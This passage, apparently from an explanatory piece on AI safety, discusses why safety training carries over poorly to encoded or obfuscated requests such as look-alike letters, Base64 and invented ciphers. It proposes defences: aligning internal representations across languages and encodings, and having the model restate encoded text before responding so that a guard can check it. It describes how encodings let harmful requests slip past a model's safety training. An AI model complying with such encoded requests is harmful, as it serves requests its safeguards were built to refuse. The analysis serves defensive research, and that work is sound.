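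So a model can learn to reason about safety and still sometimes fall back on what it learned earlier. Encoded requests might make this more likely because they differ from most safety-training examples, but the study did not test them. Its results may also overstate the problem for o1, which learned from its own kind of reasoning rather than a different model's.

Developers can also try to make safety training carry over to obfuscated text. Tülu 3's ordinary training improved its harm gap on look-alike letters but left it well below the gap in plain text. *Align Once, Benefit Multilingually* proposes a more direct method for languages, adding a term to the training objective that pushes the model's internal representations of different languages closer together, so that safety training in one language should affect the others. The same idea might work for an encoding the model already reads,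 since a developer can produce matching plain and encoded prompts automatically. It would be harder to apply to a cipher the user invents during the conversation.

A model can use written reasoning to handle an invented cipher, but only if it writes out the decoded request. A large model can read Base64 without decoding it in writing, and may then start its answer before it has put the request into a form that its safety training covers. Developers could train the model to always restate encoded text in plain text before deciding how to respond. A guard that cannot read the cipher could also check this restatement in the model's reasoning.
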